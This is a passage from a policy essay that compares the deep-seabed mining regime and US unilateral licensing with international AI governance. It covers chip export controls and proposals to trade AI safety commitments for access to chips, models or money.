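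The second reading fits the evidence better, because the Group gave up terms of little practical value and in return won recognition from nearly all the states that mattered. Its mistake was to let the United States enjoy the concessions without joining. It could have guaranteed the Council seat only until a fixed date, then let the Assembly fill it like any other. The guarantee still has no deadline. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that Italy would make way if the United States joined.

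### American licensing since 2025

The United States revived the 1980 law after leaving it almost unused for decades. On 24 April 2025, *Executive Order 14285* (Trump, 2025) instructed NOAA to speed up licences and permits for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Its two main reasons were the need for secure supplies of critical minerals and China's growing influence over the seabed. It also asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism was feasible for mining there. So the United States had not ruled out sharing income, but it wanted to design the arrangement itself.

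On 21 January 2026, NOAA changed its procedure to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time (Gibson Dunn, *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*, 2026). Previously, a company had to obtain the licence before it could receive the permit. The Metals Company filed the first combined application the next day. It asked to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its 2025 application, and estimated that the area held 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. NOAA later found the application in "substantial compliance" with its rules, according to *TMC says consolidated permit application passes US compliance*.

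That finding concerned the paperwork, and the company still had no permit. Conservation groups sued on 30 September over NOAA's certification of the exploration application, arguing that the agency withheld studies and company information that the 1980 Act required it to make public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

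The United States has fewer partners for seabed mining outside the Authority than in 1984. All seven other parties to the Provisional Understanding now belong to the Authority, and under Article 137 they may not recognise claims made outside it. The executive order offers allies help with mining in their own national waters, which raises no such conflict. The Cook Islands has agreed to cooperate with the United States on those terms, while also exploring cooperation with China. Japan began a government-backed test in its own waters in January 2026.

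Older promises do little to help The Metals Company. Its new application overlaps with the areas reserved for developing countries, whereas Groves notes that the American sites recognised in the 1980s do not.

At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, delegates said that applications made outside the Convention overlapped reserved areas by about 80,000 square kilometres. The African states, Russia, China and Panama raised concerns about the overlap. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim head, said that if others compromised the reserved areas, Pardo and everyone else who had written the common heritage into law would be "turning in their graves". France and Spain called unilateral mining in the Area contrary to international law. The American observer replied that the US government had so far only announced receiving applications.

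Members agreed that the situation was grave, but they took no joint measure against the company or the United States. They could not agree to ask the Authority's tribunal for an opinion, so they left Malta to lead work on possible questions before the next session. The Council also extended the exploration contract of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company. Mongabay reports that the Authority had found the subsidiary met all the criteria for renewal. Brazil, Germany and others insisted that the extension did not settle whether the subsidiary had complied with its contract. The company could still lose its exploration rights through a separate inquiry, according to Energy Daily, though two of its subsidiaries are contesting that inquiry before the tribunal.

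### Making exit from the seabed regime costly

A state that has not joined the Convention still has some legal duties. Mathlouthi separates the Convention's pollution rules from the bargain over who may mine, and argues that customary law requires the United States to prevent serious pollution and assess the environmental effects of mining in advance, whatever its view of Part XI. Sediment from mining machines drifts beyond the licensed area. Mathlouthi concludes that leaving the Authority concentrates responsibility on the state that issues the licence, because no international body shares it. A neighbouring contractor or island state could therefore complain of damage without first proving that the mine was illegal, though it would still need a court with jurisdiction.

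Commercial pressure may work faster. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes borrowing from the rules against illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. A fishing boat may fly the flag of a country that has joined no fisheries agreement, but its owner still has to land and sell the fish. Governments can close their ports to the boat, refuse imports without proof of a legal catch and limit subsidies. Wang would apply similar measures to mining outside the Authority, making the nodules hard to process or sell in member countries.

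Suppose a mine sells $500 million of metal a year. A 6 per cent royalty to the Authority would cost it $30 million. If ports, smelters and buyers elsewhere refused the metal and the company had to sell it for 10 per cent less, it would lose $50 million, so mining outside the Authority would cost more than paying the royalty. But the American government could remove that pressure by buying the metal itself. Trump's order calls for a study of this option, including purchase agreements and adding the metal to the national defence stockpile.

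Wang's plan also depends on countries that would have to give something up. A smelter in a member state might want the nodules, and its government might want American goodwill. A port gives up less when it turns away a boatload of fish. The Group of 77's concessions in 1994 matter here because they helped bring Japan, South Korea and the European states into the treaty, which legally bars them from recognising rights to the minerals. Before they joined, they had no such duty, and some had promised to respect American claims.

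### American refusal in AI

The United States has also refused to let a global body govern AI, but before governments had drafted any treaty. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it and Britain declined to sign a declaration that some sixty countries supported. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He rejected global governance of AI again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the same month the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

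The United States still accepts some international cooperation on AI. It sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in 2024 and later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, under which cooperation is voluntary. Like Reagan in 1982, it accepts the parts of multilateral work that do not restrict its companies.

Small groups have meanwhile taken up much of the practical work:

- **Chip controls.** In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines that the Americans could not replace, adopted matching controls in 2023.
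- **Supply chains.** In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on cooperation over minerals, chips, energy and data centres. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.
- **Safety testing.** In November 2024 nine governments and the European Union formed a network of official institutes that study and test advanced AI. Kenya was the only African member.

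The chip controls are the closest parallel to the reciprocating-states system. In both cases the United States first passed rules at home and then persuaded the few governments that could undermine them to adopt compatible ones. But the seabed partners promised to stay off one another's sites, which gave their companies no protection against anyone who had not made that promise. The chip partners control a supply, so a buyer cannot get the machines by refusing to recognise the arrangement. Excluded countries have to find another supplier or build their own machines, which China is trying to do at great expense.

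The United States has also changed the terms of access to advanced chips without giving the developing countries affected a vote. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave eighteen allies nearly free access and set limits for most other countries, including many in the Group of 77. In May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It preferred to negotiate with individual governments and promote exports of complete American systems.

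### What outsiders can do about small groups

Unlike seabed miners, AI developers do not need other countries to recognize their title, so outsiders have to find other ways to make these arrangements less attractive.

**Rules for market access** are the closest parallel to the fisheries measures that Wang describes. The European Union already imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models there, wherever they train them. Smaller countries could ask for less, such as the results of a safety test in their main languages, but they would need to ask together. Suppose a developer makes $5 million a year in profit in each of ten countries, and running a test costs $20 million a year. If only one government demands a test, the developer leaves that country because the test costs more than it earns there. If all ten demand different tests, the developer faces $200 million in costs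 for $50 million in profit and leaves them all. If they accept one shared test, it pays $20 million, keeps $30 million and has reason to stay.

The governments must also be able to go without the product for a while, which is easier if an open-weight model or a Chinese service can replace the American one for routine work.

Developing countries can play one leading state against the other only while the two remain rivals. The Soviet Union and China both reached agreements with the United States and its allies over seabed sites without needing the Group of 77's approval. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI systems, other countries would be safer but would have had no say in the terms. An agreement on who could supply which markets would end the competition that now gets those countries better offers.

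Countries may gain more by joining Pax Silica than by opposing it. The UAE and India had energy, money, engineers or customers that the United States wanted, and both are now members. Each time a country joins, the group becomes harder for the remaining countries to resist, because those with the most to withhold are no longer on their side. AI has no package deal like the one at the seabed conference to keep developing countries together.

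Outsiders should want some small groups to succeed. A network that finds a dangerous flaw in a model before release protects people in countries that never joined, so hindering its work would harm them too. Outsiders can reasonably complain that the testers may miss problems that matter mainly outside the member countries, such as a safeguard that works in English but fails in Hausa or Tagalog. The institutes would need local speakers and test questions to find such failures, so governments that can supply them have something to offer in return for a seat in the network.

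## Trading safety commitments for access to AI

Developing countries want AI that they cannot build. Leading states may come to want these countries to promise to keep dangerous AI development off their territory. Several researchers have proposed a trade in which a country would accept safety rules and inspections, and the leading states would supply it with chips, models or money.

The idea comes from nuclear policy. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed to promote civilian uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the preamble says that all parties should have the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

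### Chips, models and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides what leading states and companies could share into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. The report comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Britain.

Development resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pay for a common pool of computing, much as European states pool money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Because these resources are useful only together, a grant of computing time might be worth a great deal to Brazil and almost nothing to Chad. Both countries could spend seabed royalties equally easily.

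Access to AI systems can mean an application, a connection to a model on the developer's servers, or an open-weight model. Cost is a barrier even where the service is available. According to Dennis and colleagues, a month of moderate use of a leading model through its developer interface cost about $18 in early 2025. That was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Unlike a royalty, access is useful as soon as it starts, and a country benefits more as it uses the service more, but it loses those benefits if the supplier switches the service off.

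Cash payments would be the closest equivalent to a share of seabed royalties. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. The 1982 seabed treaty likewise set payment terms before anyone knew what the industry would earn. But no common heritage principle obliges an AI company to pay other countries, so the money would have to come from a voluntary pledge, whose legal force is doubtful, or from the home government's taxes. If it came from taxes, leading states would be asking their own voters for more foreign aid. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

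| What a country receives | What it needs to use it | Can the supplier take it back? | Nearest equivalent in the seabed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Electricity, data, engineers | No, but it can refuse to replace them | Mining technology for the Enterprise |
| Computing time or a hosted model | Internet connections, people who can adapt the tools | Yes | None |
| An open-weight model | Chips and engineers | No | Survey data on a reserved site |
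| Money | A government that spends it well | Not what it has already paid | Royalties |

Researchers also disagree about whether the definition of benefit-sharing should include safety. Dennis and colleagues define it as efforts to speed up international access to AI's benefits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), defines it as fair access "under conditions of safety". The framework's three pillars are redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

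Under the non-proliferation pillar, a country accepts limits rather than receiving a benefit. There are good reasons to plan for limits and benefits together, but the wording could matter in a negotiation. A government that accepts the Oxford definition has already agreed that the limits come with the benefits, so it will find it harder to ask for something in return for accepting them.

### The argument for an exchange

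The case for trading access for safety commitments goes like this:

1. Safety rules need wide participation, because developers who dislike them could move to a country that has not accepted them.
2. Developing countries want AI resources that leading states and their companies control.
3. Leading states can therefore offer those resources in return for participation.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares a state outside the rules to a tax haven. Such a "compute haven" would attract developers by letting them train dangerous systems without oversight. It would endanger its neighbours and undercut companies that obeyed the rules elsewhere.

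The risk looks larger to people who want to stop development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

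Both papers include a version of the exchange, as does *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an essay by an American lawyer who had previously worked at OpenAI. The three versions differ a good deal in what they would require of states that do not lead in AI and in how much say those states would have.

| Proposal | What non-leading states would give | What they would get | What they would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
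| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Safety regulation at home, and help in keeping high-risk AI from non-members | A choice of cheaper models, computing capacity, training, technical help or cash | Which benefits they want, with a say in the whole package from the start |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Rules on large training runs that meet an international agency's standards, and tracking of advanced chips | Permission to import the most advanced chips in large numbers | Probably little at first, as the agency would grow out of a network of mostly rich countries |
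| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | A ban on large training runs and some research, with inspections | Protection from superintelligence, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Very little, unless the United States and China admit them to the governing council |

O'Keefe's proposal offers developing countries the most. It says their governments should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what benefits to promise. An international organisation would set safety standards, each member would write them into its own law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe admits that many people in developing countries think nuclear benefit programmes fell short of their promises. China may also offer technology with fewer conditions, so the benefits would have to be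 generous to compete.

Belfield's offer is narrower because a country would receive only permission to buy chips. The restriction would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so a country without certification could still import ordinary ones. It could gain access to the restricted chips later by adopting the rules.

Dennis and colleagues describe a problem with this. Leading states could restrict a technology that trade would otherwise have spread, then present easing the restriction as a benefit. Suppose a country would gain 100 a year from buying chips freely, and a new control cuts that to 40. A supplier then offers access worth 70 in return for safety rules that cost the country 10. Accepting leaves the country with 60, which is better than the 40 it would get by refusing but much worse than the original 100. The supplier has gained leverage because the control made refusing worse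 for the country.

Scher and colleagues' draft would require the most. It would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

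The limit on chips explains why the draft has little effect on small users. At full speed, sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 calculations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the level at which monitoring starts and two years to reach the level at which the ban applies. A university with a few chips could therefore continue much as before.

Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first, and each could veto its decisions. They would also pay the regular budget, so other countries would not fund the agreement or control it. By contrast, developing countries as a group could still block decisions in the seabed Authority's Council after 1994.

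The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a group with one Chinese and one British-based leader, instead proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. It would cover both safety and equal development and use of AI for all countries. The paper also criticises export controls. Developing countries would have far more votes in this framework than in MIRI's council, but the United States could stay out, as it did from the seabed treaty in 1982.

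### Where dangerous development could move

Few countries could host a frontier AI training run today. Belfield expected the largest training run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Besides the United States and China, Dennis and colleagues named only France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as home to companies pursuing the most advanced AI in January 2025.

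Among developing countries, the Gulf states come closest to rivalling the United States in AI, and American advisers take that possibility seriously. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in computing. Belfield expects both countries to resent losing access to chips over inadequate regulation.

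If Chad refused to join a safety regime, a developer could not quickly move there to train AI models, because it would first have to build power stations and import tens of thousands of chips. Suppliers could block those chips without Chad's cooperation. Belfield points out that a chip agreement needs only a few producers to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

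The proposed exchange of safety commitments for access to AI has a serious weakness. The argument for it assumes that every country's participation matters, but chip controls let leading states get much of the protection without universal participation. In the seabed negotiations, the mining states' promises to respect one another's sites reduced the value of developing countries' consent in the same way.

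To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose leading states would pay $10 trillion to avoid a disaster, and a country's refusal to join raises the chance of one by 1 in 1,000. Its signature would be worth up to $10 billion to them. If chip controls cut the added risk to 1 in 100,000, the signature would be worth up to $100 million. That would still be a large sum for a small country, but no leading state has yet acted as though it valued participation so highly.

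Three things make a refusal matter more than this example suggests. The most immediate is that companies can get around the controls, through smuggling or other means. In 2026 Chinese companies were reported to have obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. A country that chips pass through can help enforce the controls by sharing customs records and inspecting data centres, so it has something to withhold even if it has no AI industry.

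Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a dangerous system that now takes 100,000 chips to train in three months would take about 33,000 chips next year, 3,700 in three years and 400 in five. Many more countries could then host the training, and suppliers would have to control ever smaller shipments of chips.

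Refusing to take part could therefore give developing countries more leverage over time, whereas refusing consent to seabed mining gave them less as metal prices stayed low. Leading states would have good reason to pay for participation early, while few countries can do harm and the controls still work. If they wait too long, prevention may no longer be possible, and they may spend their money on defending themselves instead.

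MIRI's proposal would also require governments to stop research on better training methods, which can begin with few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. A small country that welcomed such researchers could undermine the halt without owning a large data centre, so its cooperation would be worth more than its computing capacity suggests.

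A developing country is not guaranteed good terms for joining a safety agreement, even if its cooperation is needed. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, helped by benefits such as access to AI infrastructure. For countries that hold out, they mention economic sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the work. If a leading state believes that one rogue project could kill everyone, it will badly want every country's cooperation, but it will also be more willing to use force to get it.

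A wide agreement also poses a risk to countries that are not building advanced AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford, warns that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and their states. If 150 governments promise to regulate advanced AI, they may appear equally responsible, even though nearly all the danger comes from a few companies. Developing countries could reasonably make their promises conditional on what the leading states do at home.

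### Access rules in force in 2026

Anyone considering a safety commitment in return for access to AI needs to know how secure that access would be. The best evidence is the American rules on chips, which have changed often.

The Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's tiered chip rule in May 2025, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a research firm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought a better version of the tiers was still the best option, with more favourable treatment for partners such as India and chips used as leverage for deals with "swing states". Both the department and Carnegie assume that Washington decides who gets chips and on what conditions.

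From 15 January 2026, exporters could apply for permission to sell certain AI chips to China, and officials judged each case. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the strict conditions, under which Chinese buyers must show that the sale will not harm American supply or security.

Early in the year the Commerce Department also drafted a broader export rule that would have required investment from foreign companies, then withdrew it. An American official said the proposal had never got beyond an early draft (3DTested's *US Govt Revokes Controversial AI Hardware Export Rule*). In March the department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) argues that the United States is combining tighter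 review of chip sales with promotion of its own systems, infrastructure and security standards abroad.

The largest change for developing countries took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. All five belong to the Group of 77. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips would be diverted to other countries. The rule exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, so an American company building a data centre in Malaysia may not need the licence that a Malaysian company needs.

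The same rule covers remote use. A data centre that relies on advanced American chips needs a licence if it provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres. This could be expensive for a country trying to attract customers from both leading states, because buying chips from one limits what it can sell to the other.

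These rules make access conditional on helping keep American technology from China. None offers a country more chips in return for testing models or regulating dangerous training. A developing country might accept American security conditions and still have no say on AI safety.

Even a close relationship with the United States provides little protection. Singapore was one of the first members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, yet the November rule added it to the list. It can apply for licences and will probably get many of them, but it has no right to them and no vote on the next rule.

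Hosted models are easier to get. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, all three excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, and some also excluded other countries, such as Venezuela. The companies chose which countries to exclude and could change those choices without a treaty.

The wide availability of hosted models also weakens the exchange, because a leading state cannot get much in return for access that a country can already buy with a credit card. Its offer would have to include something the market does not supply, such as much lower prices, guaranteed computing capacity, or work on neglected languages. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that some benefit-sharing may be redundant for this reason.

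### Open-weight models

Countries with suitable chips can fall back on open-weight models when a supplier's terms are poor. The November rule weakens this alternative for the five countries it names by making the chips harder to get.

A safety regime could make open-weight models a much weaker alternative still to negotiated access. O'Keefe would extend export controls to the parameters of models known to pose a large risk. Scher and colleagues would stop all new training above their limit, which would end the supply of better models, including open-weight ones. People could keep using models already released, but could train them further only up to a cap of 10^23 calculations.

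Developing countries would thus give up future improvements in open-weight models as well as their own chance to build advanced AI. Suppose open-weight models are worth 80 a year to a country now and would be worth 120 in three years if they kept improving. If a regime freezes them at 80 and offers hosted access worth 100, the country gains 20 a year at first, but in three years it will be 20 a year worse off than it would have been without the regime. It should join only if it values the added safety at more than that loss, or if the leading states improve the offer.

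A government that depends on open-weight models for public services may still want limits on the most dangerous ones. Open weights protect a country from a supplier's pressure, but they also let criminals run a model with its safeguards removed. Dennis and colleagues note that harm from misused AI could cross borders and might do more damage in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond.

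Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the supply of these models depends partly on whether China joins a safety regime. If China stayed out, developing countries could keep using its models, but the regime would not restrain one of the two states that matter most. If China joined, the regime would work better but the supply of open-weight alternatives would shrink, which gives developing countries another reason to bargain before the United States and China agree.

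### Sharing AI without sharing the danger

Dennis and colleagues identify two ways that sharing AI could make the world less safe. More people would be able to misuse powerful systems, for example to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. More countries might also join the race to build advanced AI if shared technology brought them close enough to compete, and developers under pressure might skimp on testing.

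How much risk a benefit adds depends on what it lets the recipient do. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an online essay on how the US government could use such benefits strategically, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing but describes the line between them as fuzzy. A hosted model that helps a tax office read forms is clearly a benefit. Handing over the parameters of a leading model, with enough chips to retrain it, would also transfer power. Computing capacity is harder to classify, because a cluster that serves hospitals could also be used to train other AI models.

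Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow, low-risk applications in areas such as health and farming. These are useful, and a government can accept them without waiting for a treaty. But they leave the country dependent on foreign companies for advanced systems, so they do little for governments that want to develop AI on their own terms.

O'Keefe asks for benefits that are empowering for the recipient and also "robust to their defection", meaning that a country should not be able to break the safety rules and keep the chips or models it received for joining. The condition is reasonable, but it creates the hardest problem in the exchange. If a supplier can cut off a country that cheats, it can also cut off a country that votes against the supplier at the United Nations or buys Chinese telephone equipment.

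The threat of losing access grows as a country becomes more dependent on it. Suppose a government gains 100 a year from a hosted system and would take two years to replace it. If the supplier cut off access without warning, the country would lose 200, so the supplier could demand almost any concession that the country valued at less than that. If the agreement required 18 months' notice, the country would lose only the last six months before its replacement was ready, or 50. That would reduce the threatened loss by three-quarters, and the supplier could still withdraw access from a government that actually broke its commitments.

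An agreement could also have an independent panel decide whether a country had broken the safety rules before anyone cut off its access. A supplier could provide part of the benefit in forms that carry little danger and cannot be taken back, such as power lines, training or cash paid in advance. A determined government could still break its word, but a public finding that the recipient had kept the rules would make the breach harder to excuse. Neither Belfield's proposal nor O'Keefe's sets out such a procedure in detail.

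Exporting chips might eventually become safer if a chip could prove what its owner was using it for. Several international proposals, including Belfield's, would depend on such tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments cannot yet rely on the mechanisms these proposals need, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Recipients may also object to hardware that reports to a foreign government or lets it switch the chips off.

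Until such tools work, checking what a data centre is doing will require sending people there. Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. A government with large data centres on its territory can refuse inspectors entry, so it can bargain with access that export controls cannot replace. Countries without data centres lack this bargaining power, which gives them another reason to want some.

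## Private companies: seabed miners and AI developers

A government that promises to share AI, or to keep it within safe limits, is mostly making promises about other people's property. Private companies own the leading models, employ the people who build them and run most of the data centres. That gives rise to an objection to the whole idea of bargaining over AI by treaty:

1. A treaty binds the states that join it, not private companies.
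2. Private companies hold the ability to build advanced AI.
3. The leading states therefore cannot deliver what a treaty would promise, and developing countries would be bargaining with the wrong people.

The first premise is true, but governments carry out treaties by passing laws that bind companies. For example, states that join the OECD's convention against bribery must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. So the conclusion follows only if the leading states are unable or unwilling to control their AI companies. Private companies also held much of the technology during the seabed talks, and the record shows how far governments could get them to cooperate.

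### The mining consortia

Deep-sea mining was too expensive for most companies to attempt alone, so they formed consortia. The United Nations' *Sea-Bed Mineral Resource Development* (1980) describes four commercial ones:

| Consortium | Formed | Members | Test at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennecott Group | 1974 | Kennecott (US) with half, and five British, Canadian and Japanese companies with a tenth each | Parts of the system only |
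| Ocean Mining Associates | 1974 | US Steel and Sun (US) and Union Minière (Belgium), with a third each | 1978, 50 tons an hour |
| Ocean Management | 1975 | Inco (Canada), SEDCO (US), a German group and a Japanese group, with a quarter each | 1978, 30 to 65 tons an hour |
| Ocean Minerals Company | 1977 | Lockheed and Standard Oil of Indiana (US), with a Shell subsidiary and a dredging firm from the Netherlands | Completed in 1979 |

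France and Japan also had national programmes. The French one brought together three government agencies and two companies, and the Japanese government paid much of the cost of an association of 35 firms.

The tests worked. Ocean Management's converted drillship pumped nodules up from about 5,000 metres, at roughly a fifth of commercial scale. The Ocean Minerals Company leased the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had disguised as a mining vessel, for its mining tests. The main consortia then cut back because the next step, building prototype equipment, would cost far more.

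The mining companies also lacked a legal position that lenders would accept. GAO's *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* (1982), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that a full-scale mine would require at least ten more years and more than a billion dollars. The main financial institutions behind such ventures told the auditors that they would not fund further development without a satisfactory treaty, and that an agreement among the mining states was no substitute. President Reagan's special representative to the conference thought it likely that, unless the United States signed a treaty, "there will be no seabed mining industry in the United States". Low metal prices gave lenders another reason to refuse, so their answers may exaggerate how much the treaty mattered. Still, the companies wanted a better treaty, which only governments could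 negotiate.

Those governments sometimes took positions that their companies opposed. According to GAO, the United States itself proposed the limit on seabed production, because it wanted countries that mined the same metals on land to support the parallel system. The companies objected to the limit, to compulsory technology transfer and to the review conference. The conference mattered to them because it could change the rules for a company's second and third mines, and a company did not expect its first mine to recover its development costs.

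The companies took these complaints to Congress. The Reagan administration was sympathetic and stopped the talks to review the text. GAO thought some of the complaints valid and others exaggerated. It advised Congress to accept that nobody could guarantee access to minerals that no country owned.

The consortia could not stop the American government from trading away some of their interests, but they could help persuade it to change its position before it signed anything. The reliability of an American offer therefore depended on the administration that made it.

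Governments could also keep some promises more easily than others. The United States could have enforced the production limit, because a law can stop a company from exceeding its quota. It could not have guaranteed mines, or the royalties that depended on them, because no law obliged anyone to invest. An AI safety regime mainly requires companies to show restraint, which governments can impose, while an access regime requires them to supply something. A company may prefer to leave a market rather than serve it on bad terms, and a government that has promised access would then have to buy the service itself.

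### The offer to pioneer investors

Earlier drafts of the treaty did not protect money that companies spent before it took effect, and GAO thought ratification could take six or seven years. So in 1982 the conference tried to bring in the consortia with Resolution II, which offered exclusive exploration rights to early or "pioneer" investors.

A pioneer paid $250,000 to register and could claim up to 150,000 square kilometres, half of which it had to give back in stages over eight years. Once mining began, it would have priority for a production quota over everyone except the Enterprise. Besides giving up a second site, it had to train people chosen by the commission preparing the Authority's work. It also had to explore the reserved site if the commission asked, though it would get its costs back.

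The resolution named France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and identified the four private consortia by the nationalities of their members. By December 1984 each consortium had a member from a country that had signed the Convention, which was enough to register, but none did. The four states registered in 1987, and China, South Korea and a group of mainly Eastern European states followed, all with government-backed claims.

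This part of the history supports the objection. The conference offered private companies good terms, including a legal title that most of the world would respect, but the companies turned them down. They already had, or expected, licences under national laws, and they did not plan to mine soon.

### A state for every company

Because companies cannot join the Convention, Article 153 lets a private company work in the Area only if a member state sponsors it. The company must have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by that state or its nationals. If nationals of another member state control the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

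The sponsoring state must use its laws to make the company keep to its contract and to Part XI. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, worried that it might have to pay for damage caused by the company it sponsored, and prompted the Authority to ask for a legal opinion. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, answered that a sponsor is liable only if it fails in its own duties, for example by not passing suitable laws, and the failure leads to damage. The Chamber held developing countries to the same duties as rich ones because it feared that companies would otherwise look for sponsoring states "of convenience".

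The sponsorship rule addresses the first premise of the objection by giving every contractor a government that must answer for it, but the Authority applies the rule weakly. According to Roland Holst's *Exploiting the deep seabed for the benefit of humankind*, the commission that reviews applications checks where a company is registered but does not ask for evidence of who controls it. Some lawyers argue that a proper check would make several existing contracts unlawful. Roland Holst counted 22 sponsoring states in 2023, of which ten were developing countries, six of them small islands.

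### Nauru, Tonga and The Metals Company

The Metals Company is Canadian, but Canada does not sponsor it and in 2023 declared support for a moratorium on mining. The company could not have explored its reserved sites under Canadian sponsorship, so it works through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

On 25 June 2021 Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, wrote to the Authority to invoke a clause of the 1994 Agreement. If a member state reports that one of its nationals intends to apply for a mining contract, the Council must finish the mining rules within two years. If it misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application. The clause protects would-be miners from a majority that delays the rules indefinitely, and it let Nauru impose a two-year deadline on more than 160 other members.

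The African states warned that the request would probably weaken the regime. A Chilean delegate reminded the Assembly that member states, not contractors, were responsible for protecting the common heritage. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. By then members had agreed that the Council would have to consider an application but could decide whether to approve it, which greatly weakened the clause. They set a new target of 2025, which they also missed.

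Nauru's letter forced governments to spend years on rules that had been moving slowly since 2014, but the company got neither rules nor a permit. The letter also drew attention to seabed mining, and most of the governments that now want a pause took that position afterwards.

In 2025 an American subsidiary of the company applied to the US government to mine much the same areas. Investors seem to value that route, as the company's shares rose 13 per cent on the November morning when it announced that a decision was near, according to Marine Technology News. Other companies have followed, and the Center for Biological Diversity reports that several more applications are pending.

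### The inquiry and the orders of 18 July 2026

The Authority's Council responded in July 2025 by asking for an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. All 21 contractors replied that nothing they were doing put them at risk of a breach. The Authority's legal and technical commission still singled out two of them, the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries.

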